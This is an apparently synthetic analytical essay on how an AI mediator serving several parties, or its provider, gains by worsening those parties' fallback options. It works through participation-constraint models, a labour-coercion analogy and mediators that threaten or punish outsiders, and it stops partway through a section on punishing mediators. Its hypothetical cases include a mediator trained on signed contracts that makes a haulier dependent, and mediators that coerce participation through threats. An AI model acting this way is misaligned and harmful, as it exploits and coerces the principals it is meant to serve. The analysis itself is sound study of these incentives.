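# Incentives for an AI mediator or its provider to degrade its principals' alternatives

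## Participation constraints, fallbacks and baselines

An AI system can work for several parties whose interests differ, such as two firms in one supply chain, a buyer and a seller, or two governments. Economists who design rules for such groups usually require that each party end up at least as well off by taking part as by staying out. The same condition also appears in proposals for AI systems that serve more than one party. It gives each party a reason to join and some protection against a system that favours one party by harming another.

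A participation constraint requires that each party get at least as much from mediation as it would by staying out. But what a party would get by staying out can change, and the AI mediator or its provider may be able to change it. When a party's alternatives get worse, the mediator or provider can give that party less and still satisfy the constraint. This creates an incentive to weaken the parties' alternatives, or to do nothing while they weaken.

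PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes AI agents that already negotiate terms with suppliers and close deals at scale, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. These agents work only for the buyer, but the incentive to weaken alternatives is easiest to see where one system works for both sides.

### Two parties who could share one system

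*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) provides the basic set-up. Two parties, who may be states, companies or individuals, could build or buy one AI system to serve them both, or each get their own. For example, two nations might deploy a very powerful system together, or a couple might buy a domestic robot. If the two parties cannot agree on what the shared system should do, one of them may prefer separate systems, and they won't get a shared one. The couple could then end up with robots at odds with each other, and the nations could enter an arms race that leaves both less time to check that their systems are safe.

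Each party must expect to do at least as well by sharing as by acting alone, and a single refusal is enough to stop the project.

Most of the paper concerns a different requirement, Pareto optimality. A policy (a rule for what the machine does after each history of observations) is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch shows that a policy has this property exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. The weights can be 1 and 0, so a machine that serves the first party and ignores the second is Pareto optimal, even though no second party would agree to it.

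A toy example in the paper shows how much the two requirements differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from cutting it in half. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is also Pareto optimal, because Bob can only gain if she loses cake. If we also assume, which the paper does not, that the two would cut the cake in half without the robot, then Bob accepts the robot that decides by colour and refuses the one that always gives Alice the cake.

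Critch acknowledges that the theorem does not account for Bob's "best alternative to negotiated agreement" (BATNA), which is what Bob could get without a deal. This is the first of six open problems that he lists from easiest to hardest. Later in the list, he notes that Alice might exaggerate her BATNA so that Bob gives her a higher priority. None of the six problems concerns an AI system or its provider making someone's BATNA worse.

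### The terms

Suppose a dairy and the haulier that carries its milk each have planners and contract staff, and the two firms negotiate routes and rates every quarter. They then hand this work to one AI system, which draws up the joint schedule and writes the contracts. After a year, both firms dismiss the staff who used to do the work.

The dairy and the haulier are the system's *principals*, the parties that it serves and whose agreement it needs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the word this way, and the "agent" that acts for its principals can be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. In much of economics, by contrast, the principal is whoever hires or sets the terms, and the agent is the one who may walk away. The AI system is a *mediator* because it chooses or proposes joint outcomes for several principals. The company that runs it and collects the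 fee is the *provider*.

A principal's *fallback* is what it would get without the mediator. Economists call this the outside option or reservation utility. Suppose the dairy would clear 40,000 euros a month on its deliveries with its own planners, and the haulier 60,000. In practice each firm has several alternatives, such as hiring planners, going through a freight broker or subscribing to a rival system, and its fallback is the best of these. In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025), a party can likewise choose from a menu of outside options, and the designer must guarantee it at least the expected payoff of its favourite. Removing an alternative therefore hurts a firm only if it was the best one, and the loss is the gap between it and the second best.

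Write $x$ for an outcome that the mediator might choose, here a schedule together with the rates and fees that go with it, and $u_i(x)$ for what that outcome is worth to principal $i$ after fees. The *participation constraint*, also called individual rationality, is

$$u_i(x) \ge b_i \quad \text{for every principal } i,$$

where $b_i$ is the *baseline*, the level of benefit against which the constraint measures the outcome. If the baseline equals the fallback, the mediator may pick any plan that leaves the dairy with at least 40,000 euros and the haulier with at least 60,000.

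If the best joint plan is worth 130,000 euros a month before the provider's fee, the *surplus* is 30,000 euros. This is the value that the principals create through the mediator beyond the sum of their fallbacks. The fee has to come out of the surplus, since a larger fee would leave at least one firm with less than its fallback and so break the constraint. The constraint doesn't determine how the two firms share the rest.

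Some systems set the price by formula. The IT-services firm Cognizant describes a demonstration in *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) in which the buyer's and seller's AI agents must deal through one program with fixed rules. The program takes the seller's private floor and the buyer's private ceiling and sets the price halfway between them. For a holiday package with a floor of 910 dollars and a ceiling of 1,000, the price is 955. The floor and ceiling serve as baselines, and everything the program does depends on them.

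A mediator can raise the parties' total payoff and still violate a participation constraint by leaving one of them worse off. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an invented example in which two firms choose AI models to bargain over a contract, and the second firm can add a market-price tool that shifts bargaining power its way. Without mediation, each firm gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform forbids the tool, the first firm gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm loses 0.05. With the unmediated result as the baseline, a participation constraint would rule out the ban unless the first firm paid the second at least 0.05. The paper treats such losses as a fair objection to mediation and suggests that designers could, depending on the context, require that nobody be made worse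 off.

A party can end up far below its baseline if the participation constraint holds only on the day of signing. Under the cake bet, both Alice and Bob expect 27 beforehand, but once the robot sees a red cake, Bob gets nothing and would rather have his half. In *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022) impose a stricter constraint. The user can leave at any point, so what the user expects from then on must never fall below the value of leaving. This is more realistic for firms that can cancel a subscription.

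### What the formula leaves open

The constraint $u_i(x) \ge b_i$ does not specify how to measure $b_i$ or who can change it. Before the dismissals, the dairy could have cleared 40,000 euros a month without the mediator. Afterwards it would have to recruit and train planners, and might clear only 25,000 for a while. Its baseline has dropped by 15,000 euros if $b_i$ means what it could manage today, but has not changed if $b_i$ means what it could manage when it signed. Both readings fit the formula, and the choice between them matters a great deal, as the later comparison of baseline rules discusses. Suppose the haulier's fallback has slipped to 45,000 in the same way. The surplus, which is defined relative to present fallbacks, is now 60,000 instead of 30,000, although the schedule is no better.

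The usual models obscure this because they take outside options as given. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, pointed out that this assumption fails whenever a deal affects those who stay out of it. They were motivated by the nuclear arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. A country that refused to take part in a sale would still be affected by who bought the missiles. In such cases the seller's procedure helps determine what refusal is worth. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) similarly argues that a seller of information must specify what the other players will be advised to do if one of them declines for the description of the mechanism to be complete, and that this advice determines the decliner's reservation utility.

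Competitors can change a baseline too. In *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (2026), two employers want the same worker, and what the worker can demand from one depends on the other's offer. By the same logic, a rival scheduling service would support the dairy's fallback for as long as it stayed in business. Past decisions can also change a baseline. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) considers a setting where the level of a public good in one period becomes the outside option in the next, so whoever sets the level now can raise the next baseline as easily as lower it.

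Sometimes the provider runs the fallback itself. Dominic Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that in November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international centre launched an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. The system drafts an award, with a human in the loop. According to an AAA fact sheet (2025), both parties must opt in, and otherwise the case proceeds under traditional AAA arbitration. The AAA has considerable influence over how well that fallback works, so it partly controls $b_i$, even if it never misuses that control. The arrangement may also expand, as Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports plans to offer the AI arbitrator in other industries and for larger claims.

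### Whose incentive

The provider and the mediator can each gain from a lower fallback, for different reasons.

The provider wants revenue. Zhang and colleagues open with a question they attribute to banks, phone carriers and streaming companies: "How do we keep users from leaving?" Their example is a cable network that offers a discount for the first six or twelve months, with a fee for early termination, and raises the rate once the customer has become attached. In their model the provider (whom they call the principal) chooses the plan that serves it best, so long as the user never prefers to leave. They set the value of leaving, net of the cost of leaving, to zero, and note that only the difference between staying and leaving matters. The provider can therefore keep the dairy as a customer equally well by improving the service by 1,000 euros a month or by making it 1,000 euros a month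 more costly to leave, although the dairy would not regard the two as equivalent.

The mediator has no revenue of its own. It pursues whatever objective its developers gave it or trained into it, which might be the joint profit of the two firms, the number of contracts signed or the ratings that managers give its proposals. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's models, the mediator's objective may be the welfare of everyone involved or something closer to its own incentives. A mediator rewarded in training for signed contracts might fill the haulier's lorries with the dairy's milk until the haulier has lost its other customers, because the haulier would then accept more of its proposals. This could happen without anyone at the provider asking for it. A provider can also charge the firms heavily to export their own data even if the mediator itself behaves well. One would find that problem by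 reading contracts and price lists, whereas finding the first requires testing how the system behaves.

### Three ways a fallback falls

A fallback can lose value for reasons unrelated to the mediator or its provider. For example, experienced planners may retire across the region, or the freight broker that the dairy used to call may go bankrupt.

The value of a principal's fallback can also fall as a side effect of using the mediator. The dairy bought the system partly to save its planners' wages, so it dismissed them, and its managers have since stopped keeping up with routes and rates. This leads to *dependence*, where a principal's fallback has become much worse than what the mediator gives it. Neither the provider nor the mediator has to intend this.

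Someone who gains from a lower fallback may also lower it or let it decay. The provider might buy the freight broker and close it, or stop maintaining the tool that exports old schedules in a format other software can read. *Degradation* is an act, or a deliberate failure to act, by the mediator or provider that lowers a principal's fallback.

Side effects are hard to distinguish from degradation in practice, especially when the provider fails to act. A provider may drop an export tool because hardly anyone used it, or because the customers who used it were about to leave, and the two decisions look alike from outside. A rough test is whether the provider would have done the same if it had nothing to gain from the weaker fallback, but customers rarely have enough evidence of the provider's motive to apply it.

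A platform can limit its principals' choices without degrading their alternatives. Madmon and Tennenholtz use data on bargaining between AI agents to calculate that a platform could raise the two sides' combined payoff by about 11% by restricting both to one company's models. The gain depends on excluding one older model from that company's range; with it included, the two sides could settle on a worse result than with no restriction. Such a rule limits the parties' choices only within the arrangement. It would become degradation if the platform also made the excluded models harder to use elsewhere, leaving a party who left with worse alternatives.

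Bankruptcies and retirements would hurt the dairy under any system, and a firm that dismisses its planners may have judged the savings worth the risk. Degradation differs from both because it responds to incentives, which depend on the baseline and on how the parties share the surplus. When does degradation benefit the mediator or the provider, and what rule would remove that benefit?

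## How lowering a fallback loosens the constraint

Let $d_i$ be the present fallback of principal $i$, and suppose that the baseline equals it. The provider earns $V(x)$ from an outcome $x$. It can also lower the fallback of one principal, A, by an amount $g$, at a cost of $k(g)$. That cost might be the price of buying a freight broker in order to close it, or the reputation that a provider loses when it drops an export tool. The provider will use the cheapest methods first, so each further unit of $g$ costs more than the one before. Its problem is

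$$\max_{x,\; g \ge 0} \; V(x) - k(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_A(x) \ge d_A - g, \quad u_B(x) \ge d_B.$$

The *shadow price* of A's constraint, written $\lambda$, is how much the provider's earnings would rise if A accepted one unit less. One more unit of degradation makes A accept one unit less, so it brings in $\lambda$ and costs the marginal cost $k'(g)$. The provider gains by continuing as long as $\lambda$ is larger, and stops where

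$$k'(g) = \lambda.$$

A's loss appears nowhere in this condition, so the provider doesn't need to want to hurt A.

When A gets more than its fallback, the constraint is slack. The provider could already give A less but would not benefit from doing so. Then $\lambda$ is zero, and slightly weakening A's alternatives gains the provider nothing. The incentive therefore depends on whether the fallback is what keeps the provider from giving A less. It also depends on whether the baseline changes with A's present fallback, because $g$ enters the problem only through the constraint.

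### A provider that charges a fee

Suppose sharing the mediator is worth 100 to A and B together, and each has a fallback worth 30. The provider can charge at most the surplus, which is 100 − 30 − 30 = 40. If it charges 40, A and B keep 30 each.

This assumes that the provider names a fee and the principals can only accept or refuse. *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining (Osborne, 2018), starts with a game of this kind, in which one player proposes how to divide a pie and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the only equilibrium, the proposer keeps the whole pie and the responder gets no more than it would by refusing. If the responder can make a final counteroffer and neither player loses anything by waiting, the responder gets the whole pie. So the provider can hold A down to its fallback because the provider makes the final offer.

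Now let the provider lower A's fallback at a cost of $k(g) = g^2/40$. A will accept $30 - g$, so the fee can rise to $40 + g$, and the provider's profit is

$$40 + g - \frac{g^2}{40}.$$

The shadow price is 1, since everything A gives up goes into the fee. The marginal cost is $g/20$, which reaches 1 at $g = 20$. The twentieth unit costs 0.975 and adds 1 to the fee, while the twenty-first would cost 1.025.

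| | No degradation | A's fallback lowered by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 30 | 10 |
| B keeps | 30 | 30 |
| Fee | 40 | 60 |
| Cost of degradation | 0 | 10 |
| Provider's profit | 40 | 50 |
| Total for all three | 100 | 90 |

A loses 20, of which the provider gains 10 and the rest is wasted. B is no worse off, so it has little reason to object, but the provider could then do the same to B. If that costs another 10, the fee rises to 80 and the profit to 60, and each principal keeps 10.

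A and the provider could both do better by avoiding the waste. If A paid the provider 15 to leave A's fallback alone, A would keep 15 instead of 10 and the provider would make 55 instead of 50. But A would be paying to keep something it already had. The provider would also need a way to commit to the deal, since otherwise it could take the 15 and degrade the fallback anyway.

Making degradation more expensive helps A more than it hurts the provider. If the cost doubles to $g^2/20$, the provider stops at $g = 10$. A then keeps 20, the provider makes 45, and only 5 is wasted.

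### A mediator that maximises total benefit

A mediator that collects no fee can have the same incentive. Suppose its developers built it to maximise the sum of its principals' benefits, and it can choose between two plans. The first gives A 25 and B 90, a sum of 115. The second gives A 45 and B 60, a sum of 105. While A's fallback is 30, the participation constraint rules out the first plan. If the fallback falls to 20, the constraint allows it. Switching to it raises the sum by 10, but A loses 20 and B gains 30.

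The objective counts what A gets from mediation but not what A could have got elsewhere, because A doesn't go elsewhere. Although the objective is well-meaning, it doesn't protect A, whose fallback affects the sum only by limiting which plans the mediator may choose. A system that searches for ways to raise the sum therefore has a reason to remove that limit.

Under the plan worth 105, A gets 45, well above its fallback of 30, so its constraint is slack. Lowering the fallback from 30 to 26 would change nothing, but lowering it to 25 would gain the mediator 10. A slack constraint therefore rules out a gain from small reductions, but it rules out a gain from large ones only if the mediator can adjust the outcome gradually.

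A lottery between the two plans would allow gradual adjustment. If A cares only about its average benefit, the mediator can choose the plan worth 115 with probability 0.75, since A's average benefit is then 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 45 = 30, which equals its fallback. The average sum is 112.5. Each one-unit reduction in A's fallback lets the mediator raise that probability by 0.05, which raises the average sum by 0.5. The shadow price is therefore 0.5 until the fallback reaches 25.

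Payments between the principals would remove this mediator's incentive. If B pays A 5 out of its 90, A ends up with 30 and B with 85. The constraint holds, and the mediator reaches a total of 115 without changing anyone's fallback. In the earlier example, by contrast, money lets the provider turn A's weaker fallback into profit. The problem with a mediator that maximises total benefit is therefore most serious where principals can't compensate each other, as when governments bargain over things they will not trade for cash.

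### Gains to the other principal

B can gain from A's weaker fallback too. Suppose that there is no fee and that a division rule splits the surplus equally. With fallbacks of 30 each, the surplus is 40, and each principal gets 30 + 20 = 50. If A's fallback is only 10, the surplus is 60. A then gets 10 + 30 = 40 and B gets 30 + 30 = 60. In general, A gets

$$50 + \frac{d_A - d_B}{2},$$

so every unit that A's fallback loses moves half a unit from A to B. The halfway price in Cognizant's demonstration works the same way. If the seller's floor fell by 20 dollars, the price would fall by 10.

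B would pay up to 10 to see A's fallback drop from 30 to 10, so a provider could profit by selling B that service. A provider that charges a percentage of the surplus has a more direct incentive to lower fallbacks. At 10%, the same drop would raise its fee from 4 to 6, although the principals would still create 100 together. If both fallbacks fell by 20, neither principal would gain an advantage over the other, but the fee would rise from 4 to 8.

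### When the fallback does not affect the bargain

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, object to this way of predicting what bargainers will do. They argue that economists have often naively treated outside options as the *disagreement point*, the payoffs that a division rule treats as the result of no agreement. Their analysis of strategic bargaining predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it.

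Suppose that A and B are equally patient and take turns making offers over the 100. They will settle at about 50 each. If A could get 30 elsewhere, its threat to leave isn't credible, because it would be giving up 50 for 30. B can ignore the threat, just as it could if A's alternative were worth only 10. If A could get 60 elsewhere, B has to give A 60 to keep it, but no more than that. With B's fallback at 30, the two theories predict these splits:

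| A's fallback | Equal split of the surplus (A / B) | Patient bargaining (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 |
| 30 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 60 | 65 / 35 | 60 / 40 |

If patient bargaining is the right description, B gains when A's fallback drops from 60 to 50 but not from any further drop, such as one from 30 to 10. The experiment by Binmore and colleagues supported this prediction over the conventional one.

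This *outside option principle* removes the incentive when principals negotiate the split patiently, can take their alternatives only by ending the talks, and expect more from the deal than from leaving. Many arrangements with an AI mediator don't meet those conditions.

A provider that can set its fee without negotiating leaves A with exactly the value of A's fallback. The outside option already binds, so the principle itself implies that A loses when the fallback gets worse. If A and B can negotiate the fee jointly, the principle limits degradation but doesn't eliminate it. Patient bargaining would split the 100 equally between the provider and the pair, but the pair could get 60 from their fallbacks, so the provider has to settle for 40. By lowering A's fallback by 10, at a cost of 2.5, the provider can raise its share to 50. Lowering the fallback further wouldn't increase that share,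 so the provider stops at 10 instead of 20.

The principle also doesn't help A when a formula sets the split. A mediator that divides the surplus equally gives A 40 when A's fallback is 10, even if A would have got 50 by bargaining for itself. The formula includes the fallback automatically, so nobody has to make a credible threat.

Even in open negotiation, the right disagreement point depends on why the parties want to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargainers who dislike delay with bargainers who fear that the talks will break down. If talks can collapse against both sides' wishes, each side may be left with its fallback, so a weak fallback makes A more anxious to settle. A weak fallback has the same effect if A relies on it while the talks continue. For example, the dairy's own planners schedule its deliveries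 until it signs with the mediator, so a delay hurts the dairy more if they plan badly.

The principle becomes less reliable when the alternative is itself a deal that A would have to negotiate. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one good and two possible buyers, who value it at $h$ and at a lower amount $l$. In each round the seller chooses a buyer to bargain with, and chance decides which of the two proposes a price. For very patient players, the principle predicts that the seller trades with the high-value buyer at a price of

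$$\max(h/2,\; l).$$

With values of 100 and 70, the price should be 70. With values of 100 and 30, it should be 50.

Abreu and Manea find that this prediction holds if nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds. If behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, any price from 50 to 100 is possible in both examples. A seller who could sell to the other buyer for 70 may still get only 50 if everyone expects her to return to the same buyer after a failed round, because the buyers then hardly compete. A seller whose second buyer would pay at most 30 may get well over 50, because she can threaten to spend several rounds on that buyer while the high-value buyer waits. If the second buyer disappeared, she would be back at 50, so removing an alternative that the principle treats as irrelevant could hurt her.

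The principle holds again if two extra conditions are both met. A failed round with a buyer must not greatly increase that buyer's chance of trading relative to the other's, and the seller must not approach a buyer hoping that the talks fail. Both conditions seem reasonable for most markets, though Abreu and Manea leave it to researchers to judge whether they fit a particular case. I don't expect a provider to rely on the unusual equilibria where the principle fails, but they show that a principal could lose something when its second-rate alternatives disappear.

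### Coercion in the labour market

The fullest model of paying to worsen another party's alternatives comes from research on slavery, serfdom and other forced labour. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) starts with an employer and a worker who have already met. The employer chooses an amount of coercion $g$, called "guns", at a cost of $\eta\chi(g)$, where $\chi$ rises more and more steeply and $\eta$ is high where laws and institutions make coercion expensive. Guns stand for any means of making refusal worse for the worker, including armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers.

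At the same time, the employer offers a contract that sets a wage or a punishment for each outcome, success or failure. A worker who refuses gets $\bar{u} - g$, where $\bar{u}$ is the value of the worker's opportunities elsewhere. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level $a$ between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the project succeeds, at a personal cost of $c(a)$. Success produces output worth $Px$, the price times the quantity, and failure produces nothing. The contract can depend only on the result, not on the effort. The worker has no savings, so wages can't be negative. Punishing the worker costs the employer nothing.

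Write $u_h$ and $u_l$ for the wage minus any punishment after success and after failure. The worker accepts if

$$a u_h + (1-a) u_l - c(a) \ge \bar{u} - g.$$

The contract must also make the worker choose the effort that the employer wants, which requires $u_h - u_l = c'(a)$. The employer gains nothing by punishing success or rewarding failure, so the worker gets a wage after success and a punishment after failure. Together, these conditions give the wage for success:

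$$w = (1-a)c'(a) + c(a) + \bar{u} - g.$$

One more unit of $g$ cuts this wage by one unit. The employer pays it only when the project succeeds, so the expected saving is $a$. That is the shadow price of the worker's participation constraint, and the employer adds guns until

$$\eta\chi'(g) = a.$$

This is the earlier condition $k'(g) = \lambda$ again, except that the shadow price now depends on how hard the worker works.

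Coercion and effort therefore reinforce each other. A worker who succeeds 90% of the time collects the wage more often than one who succeeds half the time, so a lower wage saves the employer more. With the cost function from the fee example, $g^2/40$, the employer would choose $g = 18$ at an effort of 0.9 and $g = 10$ at 0.5. Guns also lower the wage for success, which makes high effort cheaper to obtain. Anything that makes effort more valuable, such as a higher price for the crop, therefore increases coercion, so a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer.

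In the model, an employer uses less coercion ($g$) when the worker's outside option ($\bar{u}$) improves. A higher $\bar{u}$ raises the wage for success, which makes effort more expensive. The employer settles for less effort, pays the wage less often, and gains less from each unit of coercion. The worker benefits from both the better alternative and the reduction in coercion.

Coercion always lowers the sum of the two parties' payoffs, even though it increases effort. Each unit of $g$ lowers the worker's payoff by a full unit, but the employer recovers only the fraction $a$, through lower wages after success. The rest goes into harsher punishment after failure, which benefits nobody, and the employer also has to pay for the guns. The extra effort can't make up for these losses. Without guns, the worker gets $\bar{u}$ whatever effort the employer asks for, so the effort that maximises profit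 also maximises the sum, and coercion pushes effort above that level. If guns are cheap enough, the worker works so hard that the last bit of effort burdens him more than its output is worth.

The model also predicts which skills workers will learn if they can choose before the employer buys guns. A skill useful mainly elsewhere raises $\bar{u}$, which lowers $g$. The worker therefore gains more than the skill adds to the outside option, and invests more in it than a free worker would. A skill useful mainly in the present job makes effort more valuable to the employer, who responds with more coercion. Workers therefore invest too little in such skills and may want to sabotage the employer's equipment. Employers will pay only for training that raises productivity in the job by more than it raises the outside option.

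### What carries over to an AI provider

An employer may use guns only against workers who refuse a job, but the threat also lets the employer offer worse terms to those who accept. Similarly, a provider that makes schedules harder to export does no direct harm to a dairy that stays, but it can charge that dairy more. A mediator can create the same pressure by threatening anyone who declines to take part, as the next section explains.

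In the model, employers don't compete for workers, because each worker starts out matched with an employer. A customer that has already moved its work to one system is in a similar position, but a customer that is still choosing can compare providers and pick one that is easy to leave. The model therefore fits renewals better than first contracts.

The assumption that the worker has no savings fits worst, because firms and governments can pay fees. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if the worker could make large enough payments, or if the employer could dictate effort, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on $\bar{u}$ or on the price of output. The fee example works the same way. Its shadow price is always 1, so the provider chooses $g = 20$ whether A's fallback starts at 30 or at 35. A better fallback still leaves A with more, but it does not discourage degradation. A also has no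 extra reason to overinvest in its fallback, because each unit it adds is worth exactly one unit to A.

The labour results could apply more closely where a principal has little money and its hidden effort matters. One example might be an individual user who gets a service cheaply in return for careful feedback, though nobody has modelled that case here.

Punishments matter in the labour model because they keep the worker at $\bar{u} - g$. Without them, the employer might have to leave the worker with more than the outside option to motivate effort. The constraint could then be slack, in which case guns would have no use. AI providers can't normally punish customers for poor results, but a fee can have the same effect by taking everything above the fallback.

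*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an employer who can't punish. High effort always produces good output, and low effort produces it only sometimes. Suppose that good output is worth 100, that low effort succeeds 60% of the time, and that high and low effort cost the worker 40 and 10. To get high effort, the employer has to pay at least 75 for success, which leaves the worker with 35. If the worker's outside option is 30, the constraint is slack, and lowering the option to 28 gains the employer nothing.

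When the outside option is below 25, however, the employer does better with what Fahn and colleagues call a bad job, which asks for low effort and pays just enough to match the outside option. At an outside option of 10, the employer's profit is 40 instead of 25, while the total for both falls from 60 to 50. Employers in this model can't change outside options. An employer that could do so would gain from a large reduction but not from a small one, like the mediator choosing between two plans. A worse outside option leads to less effort in this model, whereas it leads to more in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's.

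Fahn and colleagues assume that AI reduces the cost of low effort by more than the cost of high effort, which makes high effort harder to motivate. If AI cuts the cost of low effort from 10 to 5 and leaves the cost of high effort at 40, the employer prefers the bad job whenever the worker's outside option is below 42.5. An employer whose worker has an outside option of 30 would now switch to the bad job without degrading that option.

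Scale makes degradation more attractive to a provider than to an employer who coerces one worker at a time. Closing a freight broker, for example, weakens the fallback of every customer who might have used it. Suppose that one act costing $g^2/40$ lowers A's fallback by $g$ in each of two separate pairs like the one above. The provider then collects $2g$ in extra fees and would choose $g = 40$, but it stops at $g = 30$ because A's fallback is gone by then. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find a related effect when employers must buy guns before they know whether they will find a worker. The more likely employers are to find one, the more coercion they choose, just as if guns had become cheaper.

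Each provider's conduct also affects other providers' customers. In the labour model, a worker who escapes may end up with another coercive employer. If the chance of that is one half, each unit of coercion typical of the market lowers every worker's $\bar{u}$ by a further unit. Similarly, if most scheduling systems are hard to leave, switching to a rival is a poor fallback even for a dairy whose own provider has done nothing to weaken that option.

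## Mediators that punish those who stay out

Buying a freight broker to close it takes time and money. A mediator that serves several parties can lower a fallback more quickly by committing in advance to treat badly anyone who stays out. If everyone joins because of the threat, the mediator never has to carry it out. The marginal cost in the condition $k'(g) = \lambda$ is then close to zero, so a provider that gains from weaker fallbacks would choose the harshest threat available.

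### Handing a move to a mediator

In a model that Monderer and Tennenholtz published in 2009, each player in a game may hand its move to a mediator. The mediator has already announced what it will do for each group of players that might join. As Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the mediator's strategy is a *mediated equilibrium* if it makes joining the best choice for each player when all the others join. Write $N$ for the set of all players and $c_S$ for what the mediator does when the group $S$ has joined. The condition is

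$$u_i(c_N) \ge \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i,\, c_{N \setminus \{i\}}) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

This is a participation constraint. The right-hand side is the most that player $i$ can get by being the only one to stay out. It depends on $c_{N \setminus \{i\}}$, which the mediator chooses, so the mediator controls the payoff that participation has to match.

In one prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so without a mediator both defect and get 1 each.

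A mediator could cooperate for both players if both join, and defect on behalf of a player who joins alone. A player who stays out alone would then face a defector and get at most 1. Both players would therefore join and get 3, and the mediator could charge each of them up to 2 before either preferred to leave.

Suppose the game has one more action, called "harm", which gives the opponent −2 whatever the opponent does and gives its user 0 (or −2 if the opponent also uses it). Harming never gives its user more than defecting, so without a mediator we can still expect both players to defect and get 1. But the mediator can now threaten to harm anyone who stays out alone. If it charges 4, each member is left with −1, and neither leaves because a player who left alone would get −2.

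| | Defect against an outsider, no fee (A / B) | Harm an outsider, fee of 4 each (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 3 / 3 | −1 / −1 |
| Only A joins | 1 / 1 | 0 / −2 |
| Both stay out | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The table assumes the mediator charges only when both players join. Both are then 2 worse off than they would be without the mediator, even though each joins voluntarily.

The players are also in equilibrium if both stay out. If B stays out, A gets 1 by staying out and 0 by joining alone. The players could therefore escape the fee if each trusted the other to refuse. Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mainly on a stricter condition, *strong* mediated equilibrium, under which no group of players can gain by leaving together. The mediator that charges 4 fails this condition because the two players would each gain 2 by leaving together.

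However, the provider can close this escape by promising to pay 2 to anyone who joins alone. A then does better by joining whatever B does, getting 2 instead of 1 if B stays out and −1 instead of −2 if B joins. The same is true for B, so both join and the provider never has to pay.

### Restoring and worsening threats

The difference between the two threats in the table matters for judging any mediator of this kind. A *restoring* threat leaves a player who stays out with what it would have got if there were no mediator, while a *worsening* threat leaves it with less.

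Some threat is necessary in the prisoner's dilemma. If the mediator cooperated on behalf of a lone member, the other player could stay out, defect and get 5, and the arrangement would collapse. Defecting against outsiders prevents this without making anyone worse off than before. A provider can still take the whole surplus by charging 2, but no more.

A system that plans joint routes only for its members poses a restoring threat, because a haulier that refuses to join keeps its old routes. If the system also assigns loading slots at a shared depot and puts non-members at the back of the queue, non-members end up worse off than before the system existed.

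How far a threat can worsen a player's position depends on the game. Let $u_i^0$ be player $i$'s payoff with no mediator. The lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible is its *minmax* payoff. The room for a worsening threat is therefore

$$u_i^0 - \min_{c} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, c),$$

where $c$ stands for anything the mediator could do on behalf of the other players. In the plain prisoner's dilemma this is 1 − 1 = 0, so even a malicious mediator could only restore. With the harmful action it is 1 − (−2) = 3, and the highest fee rises by exactly that amount, from 2 to 5.

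This suggests testing whether a mediator is *coercive* by comparing the most its provider could earn when free to choose the consequences of refusal with the most it could earn if every refusal had to leave the refuser with $u_i^0$. With the harmful action, these totals are 10 and 4, so coercion adds 6 to what the provider could earn, whereas in the plain game it adds nothing.

A mediator may also have nothing to gain from coercion, even when a harmful action is available. If it charges no fee and only wants both players to cooperate, each gets 3 by joining, and they would join even if a player who stayed out got 1. The participation constraint is slack, so the mediator doesn't need a harsher threat.

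A coercive mediator can benefit someone outside the deal. Suppose that each player's payment of 4 covers half the cost of a flood wall that saves a town downstream 20. A restoring threat could raise only 4 of the 8 needed. The worsening threat raises all 8, leaving each player 2 worse off than with no mediator and the town 20 better off. Governments levy taxes on similar grounds, but they usually need some authority to do so, which a company that sells mediation doesn't have. The test shows whether a provider gains by making refusal worse, not whether the result is justified.

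### Learning agents and punishing mediators

A threat is harmless only if everyone gives in to it. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when some players don't. They compared two mediators in simulations with agents that learn by trial and error.

Their *Punishing Mediator* maximises the total payoff if everyone joins. If anyone stays out, it uses the members to push the outsiders' payoffs as low as possible, no matter how much this lowers the members' own payoffs. In a game about restaurant bookings, for example, it sends all its members to a restaurant that an outsider has chosen, so that hardly anyone gets a table.

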